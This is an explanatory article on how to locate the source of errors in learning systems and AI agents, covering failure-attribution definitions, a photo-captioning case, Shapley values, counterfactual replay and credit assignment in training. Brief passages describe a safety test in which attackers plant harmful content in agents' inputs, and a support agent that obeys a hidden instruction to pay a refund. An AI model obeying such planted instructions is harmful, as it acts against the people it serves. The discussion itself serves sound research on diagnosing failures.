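# Whether a learning system can find the source of its own errors

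## What can go wrong in a learning system, and where

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behavior from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. When ordinary software gives a wrong result, an engineer can check its instructions one by one to find the bad one. A learning system has no such list of instructions. Its answer depends on its training data, a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, the wording of the question, and often other programs that it called. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong answer, and different faults can produce the same wrong answer.

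In an invented case, somebody asks an AI assistant when a bridge opened. The bridge opened in 1923, but the assistant answers 1932. The mistake is easy to state, but the answer contains no hint of its cause.

### How a model comes to have an answer

The core of such an assistant is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of varying strength. Those strengths, and some similar numbers, are the model's parameters, and they store whatever the model has learned about bridges. Nobody writes the parameters by hand, and they contain no labeled entry for the bridge to look up.

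Training sets the parameters, and it starts from examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines an example as a row of input values, possibly with a label, which is the answer that goes with them. For a language model, ordinary text supplies both. The words so far are the input, and the next token (a word or a piece of a word) is the label. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a formula then turns the prediction into a single number, the loss, which measures how far the prediction was from the label. Suppose a page in the training data reads "The bridge opened in 1923", and treat the year as one token. The usual loss for that token is

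loss = −ln p(1923 | the preceding words)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the year on the page. At p = 0.2 the loss is about 1.61, and at p = 0.8 it is about 0.22. A procedure called gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss, so after enough pages of this kind the model gives 1923 a high probability.

The loss compares the prediction with the label, and nothing in its formula refers to the bridge itself. Google uses a separate term, "ground truth", for what actually happened. If the page wrongly gives the year as 1932, the same procedure makes the model better at producing 1932, and the loss falls exactly as it would if the year were correct.

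The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers train a model. In pretraining, which comes first and takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns a broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. A model would normally learn the date of a bridge in pretraining, while post-training has more to do with how it produces that date when asked.

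Using the finished model is called inference. The parameters ordinarily stay fixed during inference, so what the model has learned about the bridge stays the same however many users complain. The context does change from one question to the next. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for software engineers from the AI company Anthropic, defines context as the set of tokens the model has before it when it generates an answer. These include the user's question, the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the surrounding software has fetched. The answer also depends partly on chance, because the software often picks the next token at random from among the likely ones.

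Many assistants built on large language models (LLMs) are now agents, which Anthropic describes as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool may be a web search, a database or a program that runs code. The agent calls a tool, the result goes into the context, and the model decides on the next step. Because the context has a limited size, an agent on a long task may also keep a memory, such as a file of notes that it can read later. The model is only one part of this system, and the other parts can also fail.

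### Three places where the error can begin

An error may come from the training data. For example, the wrong date could have started with a local newspaper that swapped two digits in an anniversary article. A tourist website copied the article, and dozens of pages copied the website. The model saw 1932 far more often than 1923 in pretraining, so it learned 1932, and no later step malfunctioned. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call such errors imitative falsehoods and give the example of the common belief that Thomas Edison alone invented the light bulb. They also list contradictory sources, outdated facts, and subjects so rare that the model hardly sees them. A mislabeled example does similar harm on a smaller scale, as when a person who grades answers for fine-tuning marks 1932 as correct. The fix is to correct the data and train again, because editing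 the web pages alone doesn't change the model's existing parameters.

Suppose instead that every page has the right year. The model can still answer 1932. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical analysis, argues that even if the training data contained no errors, the objectives that developers optimize in training would lead a model to produce some. So a wrong answer is weak evidence of wrong data. The fault may lie in stored knowledge, meaning what the parameters hold and what the model can get out of them. In the bridge example, such a fault could have arisen in three ways.

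- The model never retained the date. The bridge appears on one obscure page, training left no usable trace of it, and the model produces a year that would be plausible for a bridge of that type.
- The model holds a wrong date. It has run the bridge together with another one, a few miles upstream, that did open in 1932.
- The model holds the right date but can't reach it. Given the opening of the encyclopedia article, it completes the sentence with 1923. Given a casual question in different words, it answers 1932.

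In the terms of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), the first history is an empty shelf and the last is a full shelf behind a locked door. The paper points out that a test that only counts right and wrong answers can't distinguish the two. An empty shelf calls for changes to pretraining, such as a larger model or wider coverage in the data. A lost key calls for changes to post-training, or for letting the model work through intermediate steps before it answers. The confusion of two bridges calls for further training that separates them.

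The line between faults in the data and faults in stored knowledge is not sharp. If no page about the bridge ever reached the model, the model lacks the fact because of a gap in the data. A workable rule is to check whether the data contained the right example. If it did, and the model still lacks the fact, the fault is in storage.

Finally, an error may begin while the system is processing the question, even if the data and the stored knowledge are sound. The town may have two bridges, and the assistant may assume the question is about the newer one. An agent may find 1923 in a public register, swap the digits when it writes its notes, and later answer from the notes. The register itself may be wrong and return the year of a renovation. Or the serving software, which runs the model on the company's machines, may have a bug that cuts off the part of the context containing the right year.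 None of these errors calls for retraining. The assistant should ask which bridge the user means, the agent needs a check on its notes, the owner of the register must correct the record, and an engineer must patch the software.

Processing errors can occur in many more ways in agents. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into ten types under three headings. Failures of reasoning include relying on irrelevant or misleading context, overlooking something earlier in the record and not following an instruction. Failures of control flow include stopping too early and repeating steps for no reason. Failures of action include calling a tool incorrectly or choosing one that contradicts the reasoning just before it. If an agent stops at the first search result and reports 1932, that would count as premature termination. The headings classify a failure by where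 it appears in the record of the run, which may not be where it began.

### Why the answer does not give its origin away

Other authors divide the sources of error differently. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, locate bugs in the data, the learning program, or the framework, which is the software library that program runs on. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use data, training and inference, and Alansari and Luqman distinguish six stages of development. These schemes suit a builder who has to decide which stage to change. The division into data, stored knowledge and processing suits an investigator, because each place requires examining something different: the training data, the parameters, or the record of what the system did with one question. However, this division has no separate category for a bug in the learning program,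 which appears only through its effect on the parameters.

No division of this kind separates causes cleanly. Lamba and colleagues call theirs an analytical abstraction and stress that causes interact across stages. In the bridge example, suppose most pages give 1923 and a few give 1932, so the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the right year and 0.3 to the wrong one, and this time the random choice falls on 1932. Better pages, a more accurate memory of the same pages, or a rule that always takes the most likely token might each have prevented the wrong answer.

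A wrong answer can also become harder to detect as the model continues writing, because each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. After wrongly dating the bridge to 1932, the model may describe it as a public works project of the Depression, which fits the date. Alansari and Luqman describe this as a snowball effect. The added detail looks to a reader like support for the date, but the model based that detail on the date.

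Such answers are commonly called hallucinations, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system generates and presents as factual. This definition describes how the output looks, so it fits the copied misprint, the empty shelf and the faulty register equally well and helps little in choosing a repair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, warns against treating symptoms instead of root causes and matches remedies to types of failure: retries for tool errors, better instructions for errors of reasoning, and grounding (tying answers to reliable sources) for hallucinations. The handbook concedes that one visible failure often involves several of these types. A mismatched remedy can have no effect. If the register is at fault, the agent will still read 1932 from it even after the developer retrains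 the model on perfect data.

### Noticing, finding and repairing

The symptom of an error is the place where it becomes visible. Its source is the part or event whose correction alone would have made the outcome right, though this definition has its own difficulties. The two can be far apart. Suppose that in 2026 a city has an agent list every bridge more than 100 years old for a special inspection. A bridge built in 1923 is 103 years old and belongs on the list, but if the agent has the date as 1932, it calculates an age of 94 and leaves the bridge out. The symptom is a missing line in the inspection list, with no date nearby to point to the source. Errors can also fade before they reach the outcome, as Zhang and colleagues note of machine learning systems in general. If the agent had only needed to know whether the bridge was more than 50 years old, the wrong date would have done no harm,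 but it would have remained in place for the next task.

Dealing with an error takes three separate abilities. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, localization is finding where it went wrong, and correction is putting it right. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gives each an exact form for a mathematical problem P and a written solution S with steps s₁ to sₙ:

- Detection: given P and S, decide whether S is correct.
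- Localization: given P and an incorrect S, name the step k where the first error occurs.
- Correction: given P and S, and optionally k, produce a new solution whose final answer is right.

Li localizes errors only within the written steps, which is reasonable for arithmetic but may not go far enough for the bridge. If the model simply recalled the wrong year, the written solution has one step, and the source of the error may be a decades-old newspaper article.

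Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next, because each needs something different. Detection needs a right answer to compare with. A visitor who reads 1923 on the bridge's plaque has detected the error but doesn't know its source. A right answer is often unavailable, because people build these systems to answer questions whose answers they don't already have. Testers call this the oracle problem. Localization needs access to the data, the parameters or the record of the run, and a way to test suspected causes. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) treats localization as harder than repairing an error whose location is known. Correction needs the power to change the part at fault. A developer who traces the date to the old misprint still has a model that answers 1932, and one who traces it to the register may be unable to change the register because someone else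 owns it.

An answer can also become correct without anyone finding the source of the error, which is why the word "optionally" matters in Li's third definition. A user who asks the same question again may get the correct answer, 1923, by chance, and the next user may get 1932.

One question is whether anyone can find the source of an error, including a developer who has the training data, the parameters and full logs, and who can change one suspected cause and run the system again. Another is whether the system can find it itself. Even if someone else can, the system may not be able to, because it usually has much less to work with. A model that has learned the wrong year and checks its answer against what it has learned will find that the two agree. It can't see the newspaper article or tell that a page was missing. The agent that took notes seems to have a better chance, because the register's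 entry and the miscopied year may both still be in its context, where it could notice the difference by rereading them.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. A model alone has only its parameters and its context. With a search tool, it can look up the bridge, but then the evidence that the date is wrong comes from outside the model, and finding that the date is wrong detects the error without locating its source. The user may have only the assistant's explanation of its mistake to go on, so the second version of the question is partly about accountability.

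## What makes something the source of an error

Calling an event the source of an error means claiming that the outcome would have been right if that event had gone right. The claim is counterfactual because it describes a run that never took place. An investigator can check it with a counterfactual test, changing the suspected cause, leaving everything before it alone and running the system again. The test is usually enough to identify the source when a run contains a single mistake. It is much less conclusive when several things went wrong, or when one part of the system was meant to catch another part's mistakes. Researchers then need an exact definition of the source, and they have chosen different ones.

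### Two definitions

For agents, the usual starting point is the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistaken step in a failed trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of steps an agent took, is a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct step would make the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest is the source.

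*Who Broke the System?* (2026) contains a stricter version. To get R(τ, t), take the failed run τ, put the ideal action in place of step t, and let the same agents carry on from there. Then

K(τ) = { t : R(τ, t) succeeds }

source = the smallest t in K(τ), if K(τ) has any members

This is the earliest-repair definition. The two papers differ over what happens after the corrected step. In the stricter version, the agents may make more mistakes. In the version by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this is too broad. A harmless early mistake would count as decisive, because correcting it and every later mistake is bound to produce a success. The stricter version avoids this problem, but under it some failures have no source.

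Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, start from a different idea. Their paper introduces TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs, and they place the source at the earliest step where failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t fails

The point-of-no-return definition and earliest repair can give different sources for the same error. Suppose the agent that miscopied the bridge's date from the register into its notes did so at step 3. At step 5, a component that checks the notes against the register misses the mistake, and at step 6 the agent answers 1932. Correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have saved the run, so under earliest repair the source is step 3, the earlier of the two. Under point of no return it is step 5, because until then the checker could still have saved the answer. Chen and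 colleagues give almost this case as an example and assign the failure to the checker.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs, uses the opposite rule. A later step that only carries out, passes on or exposes an existing error never replaces the step that introduced it as the source. Both rules are reasonable, because people need to find the step that introduced an error to learn how the bad information got in, and the step that missed it to learn which safeguard failed.

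The weak spot in the point-of-no-return definition is the word "feasible". If a system always gives the same output for the same input, each point in the run has exactly one continuation, so a failed run was bound to fail from step 1, whatever went wrong later. If the system picks its words partly at random, some very lucky continuation could nearly always save the run, so failure becomes inevitable only at the very end. In practice, Chen and colleagues avoid both extremes by asking which component had the duty to recover the run. This is sensible, but the answer depends on how somebody assigned the roles.

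The choice of definition seems to matter often. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a fault first entered each run and compared it with the human labels published by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. The two matched in 40 of 88 runs. In 37 runs the fault entered before the labeled step, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption that the agents acted on at that step. In the other 11 it entered later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labeled error and a different one made the run fail. Claude, an AI model, read the runs for this study, and nobody has yet compared its records with human ones, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

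### A caption with three imperfect components

The difficulty predates agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies a system that captions photographs using three learned components in sequence. A detector lists the objects and activities it finds in the image, with a score for each word. A writer, which is a language model with no access to the image, turns the words into 500 candidate sentences. A ranker then compares the sentences with the image and picks one. For one photograph, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph contained no blender.

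The detector listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57. The writer used the word in an implausible sentence, and the ranker chose that sentence even though it contained a low-scoring word. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) adds that the sentence was only 108th on the writer's own list.

To apply earliest repair, we remove "blender" from the detector's list and rerun the remaining steps. If the result is a good caption, the detector is the source. We can't be sure of this without the rerun, because the writer's other sentences for this image weren't very good either. Under point of no return, the source is a later component, because a good caption was still possible after the detector's error. It is the ranker if any of the writer's 500 sentences was good enough, and the writer if none was. There is therefore a defensible case for calling any of the three the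 source.

Nushi and colleagues call such components entangled because how well one performs depends on what it receives from the others, so an engineer can't judge it alone. Kästner and colleagues trace the problem to missing specifications. In a tax program, each component has an exact task. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the deductions component still did its job, and the income component is at fault. But there is no such specification for which sentences a caption writer should produce from the words "blender", "on" and "cake". Kästner and colleagues concede that ordinary software can be messy too. In one of their examples, a blog plugin that turns ":]" into a smiley spoils another plugin's tag, "[:weather:]", even though each plugin works as intended on its own.

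Entanglement can also make a correct repair harmful. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the captioner wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The picture showed a keyboard but no computer. When people corrected the detector's list, the caption got worse because it now mentioned a person, who wore the glasses and held the bear. The component that writes the captions had apparently assigned too low a probability to a bear in glasses, and so added a person to wear them. The detector had made a mistake, but correcting it alone did not fix the caption, so by the counterfactual test that mistake was not the source of the failure.

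To find out which repairs would improve the captions, Nushi and colleagues hired online workers to do by hand what a better component would do. The workers corrected the detector's lists, removed the writer's bad sentences and chose better captions for the ranker. Other workers then rated the captions for 1,000 images. The share of satisfactory captions was 57.8% for the original system. It rose to 68.0% with the detector corrected, 59.3% with the writer corrected, 73.6% with the ranker corrected and 86.9% with all three corrected. The designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the ranker helped more.

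### Sharing out the blame

When two components are entangled, testing one repair at a time can mislead badly. Take an invented captioner with a flawless ranker, whose captions people score from 0 to 100:

| Components fixed | Caption quality |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Detector only | 50 |
| Writer only | 40 |
| Both | 90 |

An engineer who tests each repair alone will miss the writer's fault. Fixing only the detector adds 10 points and fixing only the writer adds none, but fixing the writer after the detector adds another 40. The writer's fault had no visible effect while the detector was giving it bad words. Starting from the repaired system and restoring one fault at a time creates a different problem, because it overstates the faults' combined effect. Restoring the old detector lowers the score by 50 points and restoring the old writer lowers it by 40, for a total of 90, but the two faults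 together lower it by only 50.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team, avoids both distortions. It considers every order in which the repairs could happen and averages what each one adds:

- Detector first, then writer: the detector adds 10 and the writer adds 40.
- Writer first, then detector: the writer adds 0 and the detector adds 50.

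The detector's share is (10 + 50) / 2 = 30, and the writer's is (40 + 0) / 2 = 20. The shares add up to 50, the combined effect of the two repairs.

One repair alone adds 10 points, and the other alone adds none. The remaining 40 points appear only when both repairs are in place, and the Shapley value gives each component half of them. This equal split is a fairness convention that nothing in the captioner's behavior requires, but it is reasonable because neither repair can produce those points alone.

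The shares also depend on how the system is divided into components and what counts as fixing one. Dividing the writer into two parts could change the shares, and replacing a component's output with perfect output can give very different scores from improving it modestly. The calculation also requires measuring quality for every combination of repairs, which takes 4 measurements for two components and 1,024 for ten. Even then, the shares are a poor guide to choosing repairs. An engineer who can make only one repair will gain 10 points by fixing the detector and none by fixing the writer, whatever the writer's share of the blame.

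The repairs to the real captioner interacted less than this on average. Made separately, the three repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, while making them together gained 29.1. But an average over 1,000 images can hide strong interactions that improve some captions and worsen others, as happened with the teddy bear.

### Why reading the record is not enough

All these tests involve running something again. Most explanations of agent failures instead come from a person or a model who reads the transcript of the run and names the step at fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred along with it.

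A transcript records only what happened. A reader can see that the agent miscopied a year into its notes and later gave a wrong answer, but can only guess what it would have answered with correct notes. The guess is often good, but a long run usually contains other oddities, perhaps a visit to an unreliable website or a skipped check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of agent failures, which found that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. Someone who reads only failed runs may well blame the skipped checks.

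A large number of transcripts isn't enough to identify the source of an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 24,000 recorded runs from a safety test in which attackers plant harmful content where an agent will come across it. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% arrived in an online service's response, and the rest in local files, memory or tool descriptions. But the test's designers had put 84.6% of the classified tasks in the service-response channel, so the high share isn't evidence that this channel is more dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and of behavior, the odds of success through a service response were 1.15 times those for the local channels. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so these data can't show a difference in either direction.

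Researchers often define the source of an error by a counterfactual but don't test it. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the judge in *Who Broke the System?* only reasons about the log. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise has a model assess whether a repair would have worked, instead of replaying the run with the repair. Such assessments can be useful hypotheses, but models so far correctly identify the step labeled as the source in only a minority of cases.

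### Restoring a run exactly

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want claims about causes to be based on a counterfactual that has actually been run. The investigator freezes the run partway through, changes only the suspected part of the history that the agent sees, and lets the same agent continue. This works only if the frozen state matches the state the run was in, an assumption they tested.

One experiment used a simulated environment in which tool calls fail at random. A fixed script made the agent's decisions, so no language model added randomness. The experiment compared the live run with runs restored from snapshots saved at 24 points. The restored snapshots were identical to the originals byte for byte, and each restored run began from the same seed (the number that fixes a program's sequence of random numbers) as its live counterpart. Even so, the restored run diverged from the live one at 9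 of the 24 points when 5% of tool calls failed, and at 20 when 20% did.

The snapshots were missing only the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. A program takes these numbers in order from a fixed sequence, and the live run had already used some of them by the time of the snapshot. The restored run started again from the beginning, so its tool calls failed in different places. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 runs matched at both failure rates.

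A developer could easily miss this fault by comparing restored copies only with each other. Five copies agreed at all 24 points because they all started wrong in the same way. Finding the error requires comparing a copy with the live run or with a run rebuilt from the first step.

The harm such errors do is less clear. The final grade did not change in any condition, because the script retried until its tools worked. The experiment shows that a replay can go wrong unnoticed, but not that anyone has blamed the wrong step as a result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also did not measure how a language model would react to the altered tool failures. Exact replay may be impossible with a model on somebody else's servers. They sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 calls.

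### When runs are random

Without exact replay, a single rerun proves little, since an agent that failed once may succeed the next time with nothing corrected. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore estimates how much each step changes the probability of a bad outcome. The method keeps the steps before step k, has the same model choose step k again from the same state without being given a correct action, and lets the run finish. After many repetitions, the share of bad outcomes shows how much still depended on step k. Shah reports a confidence interval for each estimate.

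Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to pay a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, makes the payment and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the model decides to refund in 70% of tries. Rerunning the agent from the decision lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 70%. Rerunning it from the payment changes nothing, because the decision has already been made. Rerunning it from the harmless lookup also gives 70%, because the agent has to make the decision again. The size of the effect therefore can't distinguish the decision from the lookup. Shah takes the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision, and calls it the point of commitment.

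This is close to the point-of-no-return definition, but it requires only that choosing again no longer helps measurably, not that every continuation fails. With too few reruns, a small effect at a late step can't be distinguished from noise, so the rule gives a step that is too early.

Shah uses Shapley values for failures that need two mistakes at once. In one artificial test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong in 30% of tries. Failure is certain if both steps are kept as they happened, but has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if both are chosen again. Dividing the difference of 0.91 equally gives each step 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that played no part. So far Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases. It doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as paying refunds, because an investigator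 can't repeat those actions a hundred times to find which step was responsible.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with luck by borrowing the placebo from medicine. They restore a simulated run to the moment before a chosen step, insert a corrected action and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action, and subtract:

effect of the repair = success rate with the corrected action − success rate with the original action

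The subtraction is necessary because the agent can sometimes succeed on a second try without any correction. When the original action was replayed at randomly chosen steps of 62 failed runs, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations.

### One answer, several or none

If an investigator specifies how a run continues after a change, then whether that change would have altered the outcome has one answer, or one probability if the system is random. The question "What was the source?" has one answer when the run contains a single fault that nothing later could have caught, and in that case the two definitions agree.

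When a failure requires two faults together, correcting either one prevents it, so either can be called the source. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the amount would prevent the failure. They also measured such a case, a 44-step run in which correcting an e-mail at step 43 led to success in 5 of 5 continuations, against 1 of 5 with the original e-mail. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 led to success in 3 of 5, against 0 of 5 with the original step. Choosing one step as the source requires a convention, such as "the earliest" or "the one whose job it was". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* openly breaks ties this way, using responsibility rules fixed in advance.

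Earliest repair identifies no source when either of two faults is enough to spoil the result. If the invented captioner needs a score of 80 to pass, no single repair gets it there, so the set K(τ) is empty. The Shapley shares are still 30 and 20, but they show how to divide the loss, which is a different question. Failures like this may be fairly common. In 34 of 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also reached the failure. For 5 of the 62 failures in the experiment by Canale and Soulis, none of 13 models found a single action that repaired the failure. That is weaker evidence, since a better choice of action might have worked.

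The people who label failures run into the same trouble. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared pairs of annotators working on the same run, 40.3% of pairs named the same step and 38.1% named steps more than 20 apart. Some of that disagreement surely comes from misreading long logs. But Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, rechecked 29 of the labels from Zhang, Yin and colleagues and judged 14 of them uncertain, for reasons that more careful reading would not remove. In 9 of the 14, the agents had started over with a new plan at least once, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In the other 5, the fault lay between two agents. In one of these runs, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. A data set that records only one step per failure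 has to leave out one of these errors, and anyone who names the omitted one gets no credit.

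## Credit assignment: how training decides what to change

After each batch of examples, a training program adjusts millions or billions of parameters. It does this thousands of times, too often for anyone to spend hours investigating each error. The problem of determining which parameters to change, and by how much, is called credit assignment. The usual solutions reduce errors very effectively, but mostly without finding out where the errors came from.

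### The problem and its two forms

Minsky (1961) gave the classic statement of the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game, but the result is only a win, a loss or a draw. Minsky imagined a task with a million decisions and considered giving each one a millionth of the credit for success. He thought this could work only if the decisions were largely independent, and that machines whose decisions were that independent would be weak problem solvers.

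One of his examples was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn programming. It generated random programs of 64 instructions, ran them, and used each success or failure to reinforce the individual instructions. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about 1,000 times as long as chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so a separate score for each one meant little. The photo captioner's components depended on one another in much the same way.

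Passing credit from one part to the next can also go wrong. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes the classifier systems that John Holland began to study in the 1970s. These systems were made of small rules, and a rule that produced a good output shared its reward with the rules that had activated it. Some rules then accumulated a lot of reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves.

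*Reinforcement Learning*, a short introduction to the field, defines two forms of the problem. Structural credit assignment means working out which part of the system, such as which parameter, contributed to a result. Temporal credit assignment means working out which earlier action contributed to it. A language model that learns the bridge's date from a web page has only the structural problem, because the right token is available immediately after each prediction. An agent that receives one reward after sixty steps has both problems.

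### Backpropagation with two weights

Backpropagation is the standard answer to the structural problem. It calculates each parameter's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent then changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient.

Two parameters, or weights, are enough to show how this works. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂:

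y = w₁ · w₂ · x

Let x be 1 and the right output 2. The sound values are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, but w₁ is wrongly 3. The first weight turns the input into a middle value h = 3, and the second turns h into y = 6. With half the squared error as the loss, L = ½(6 − 2)² = 8. Backpropagation now works from the output back to the input:

- The loss changes with y at a rate of y − 2 = 4.
- Because y = w₂ · h, the gradient for w₂ is 4 × h = 4 × 3 = 12.
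- For the same reason, the gradient for h is 4 × w₂ = 4 × 2 = 8.
- Because h = w₁ · x, the gradient for w₁ is 8 × x = 8 × 1 = 8.

Suppose gradient descent subtracts a hundredth of each gradient. Then w₁ falls from 3 to 2.92 and w₂ from 2 to 1.88. The output improves from 6 to about 5.49, but the correct weight, w₂, changes 50% more than the faulty one, w₁.

The calculation is correct. A gradient measures sensitivity, and the output is more sensitive to w₂ because w₁ is too large. Any change in w₂ is multiplied by 3 before it reaches the output, so the error in w₁ increases the correction to w₂.

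If training continues in very small steps, it ends near w₁ = 2.39 and w₂ = 0.84. Their product is 2 and the loss is zero, but w₁ is still more than twice its correct value, and w₂ is now wrong too.

On this one example, any two weights whose product is 2 do equally well, so no calculation from the example alone could single out w₁ as the faulty weight. Calling w₂ = 2 correct makes sense only if w₂ matters somewhere else. Suppose the network has a second output, z = 5 · w₂, which should be 10. It was 10 before training and is about 4.2 afterwards, but nobody will notice unless they test it.

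Once the training data also include the second output, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 give both right answers. Gradient descent from the same starting point will reach these values if its steps are small enough. w₂, which was already correct, falls at first and then recovers. The procedure never identifies w₁ as the source of the error, but the extra data rule out the repair that leaves w₁ wrong. Gradient descent can therefore remove the source of an error, but whether it does depends on what else the training data cover.

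### One reward for a whole answer

Temporal credit is harder because the feedback comes late. One old remedy is to learn from predictions made along the way. Minsky described a checkers program by Samuel that compared its quick rating of a position with the result of looking several moves ahead, and used the difference as a signal at every move. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton generalized this kind of idea into a method that learns from the change between successive predictions. If a program estimates its chance of winning at 60% and, a move later, at 30%, it can learn from the drop before the game ends.

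Modern methods express the same thought as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average reward the system receives from situation s onward, and Q(s, a) is the average after it takes action a there. Suppose a model halfway through a proof would finish it correctly 60% of the time, but only 20% of the time after writing a particular next line. That line has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

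The difficulty lies in estimating V. One approach trains a second model, called a critic, to predict it at every token. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, an accurate critic is notoriously hard to train when an answer runs to thousands of tokens. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the dominant algorithm for training on checkable answers, does without a critic. The model answers the same question several times, a program checks the final answers, and each answer gets

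advantage = its own reward − the average reward of the group

Some training methods sample a group of answers to the same problem and score each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.25, so the right answer scores 0.75 and the others −0.25 each. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives that answer's score, so if a wrong solution contains nine good lines and one slip, all ten get the same penalty. The checker can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a form that the checker doesn't match, so every sound step counts as part of a failure.

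This crude rule works because of averaging. A useful opening line will sometimes appear in wrong answers and be penalized unfairly, but across many answers it will appear more often in right ones. *The Credit Assignment Problem* likewise argues that when every action before a reward gets credit, good actions still get more of it on average, though with more noise.

The problem gets worse as runs get longer. Zhang puts a single reasoned answer at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, while agents may take over 100 turns and use several hundred thousand tokens. If the run fails, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. By the survey's rough estimate, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower in a 100-turn run than in a single turn. In one study that the survey cites, agents trained with this kind of reward settled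 into repetitive behavior.

### Scoring steps and restarting from them

One improvement is to reward the steps of a solution as well as the answer. People can mark each step by hand, but Math-Shepherd, as Zhang describes it, automates the marking. It has a model continue several times from each step and labels the step correct if enough continuations reach the right answer.

In an invented four-step solution, the continuations might succeed 80% of the time after step 1, 75% after step 2, 10% after step 3 and never after step 4. The big drop at step 3 suggests that the error started there. Shah's method does something similar for agent runs, but here the measurement feeds back into training. VinePPO, another method in the survey, makes such estimates during reinforcement learning and uses them in place of a critic. The drawback is that every point tested needs its own set of continuations.

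To save that computation, developers often train a process reward model, which predicts a step's score without running any continuations. These predictions can be wrong. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on finding flawed steps in solutions with correct answers and found that many of the models were too critical, objecting to minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction. How a method combines the scores also matters. If it adds them up, a model can get a good total by surrounding one bad step with many safe ones. A method called PURE therefore replaces the sum with the lowest score among the steps still to come.

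Restarts give better evidence than scores, but like replays of failed runs, they depend on exact restoration. Feeding the earlier text back into a model may not restore its internal state. Zhang adds that the branches being compared must also share the same rules for continuing the run and for earning reward.

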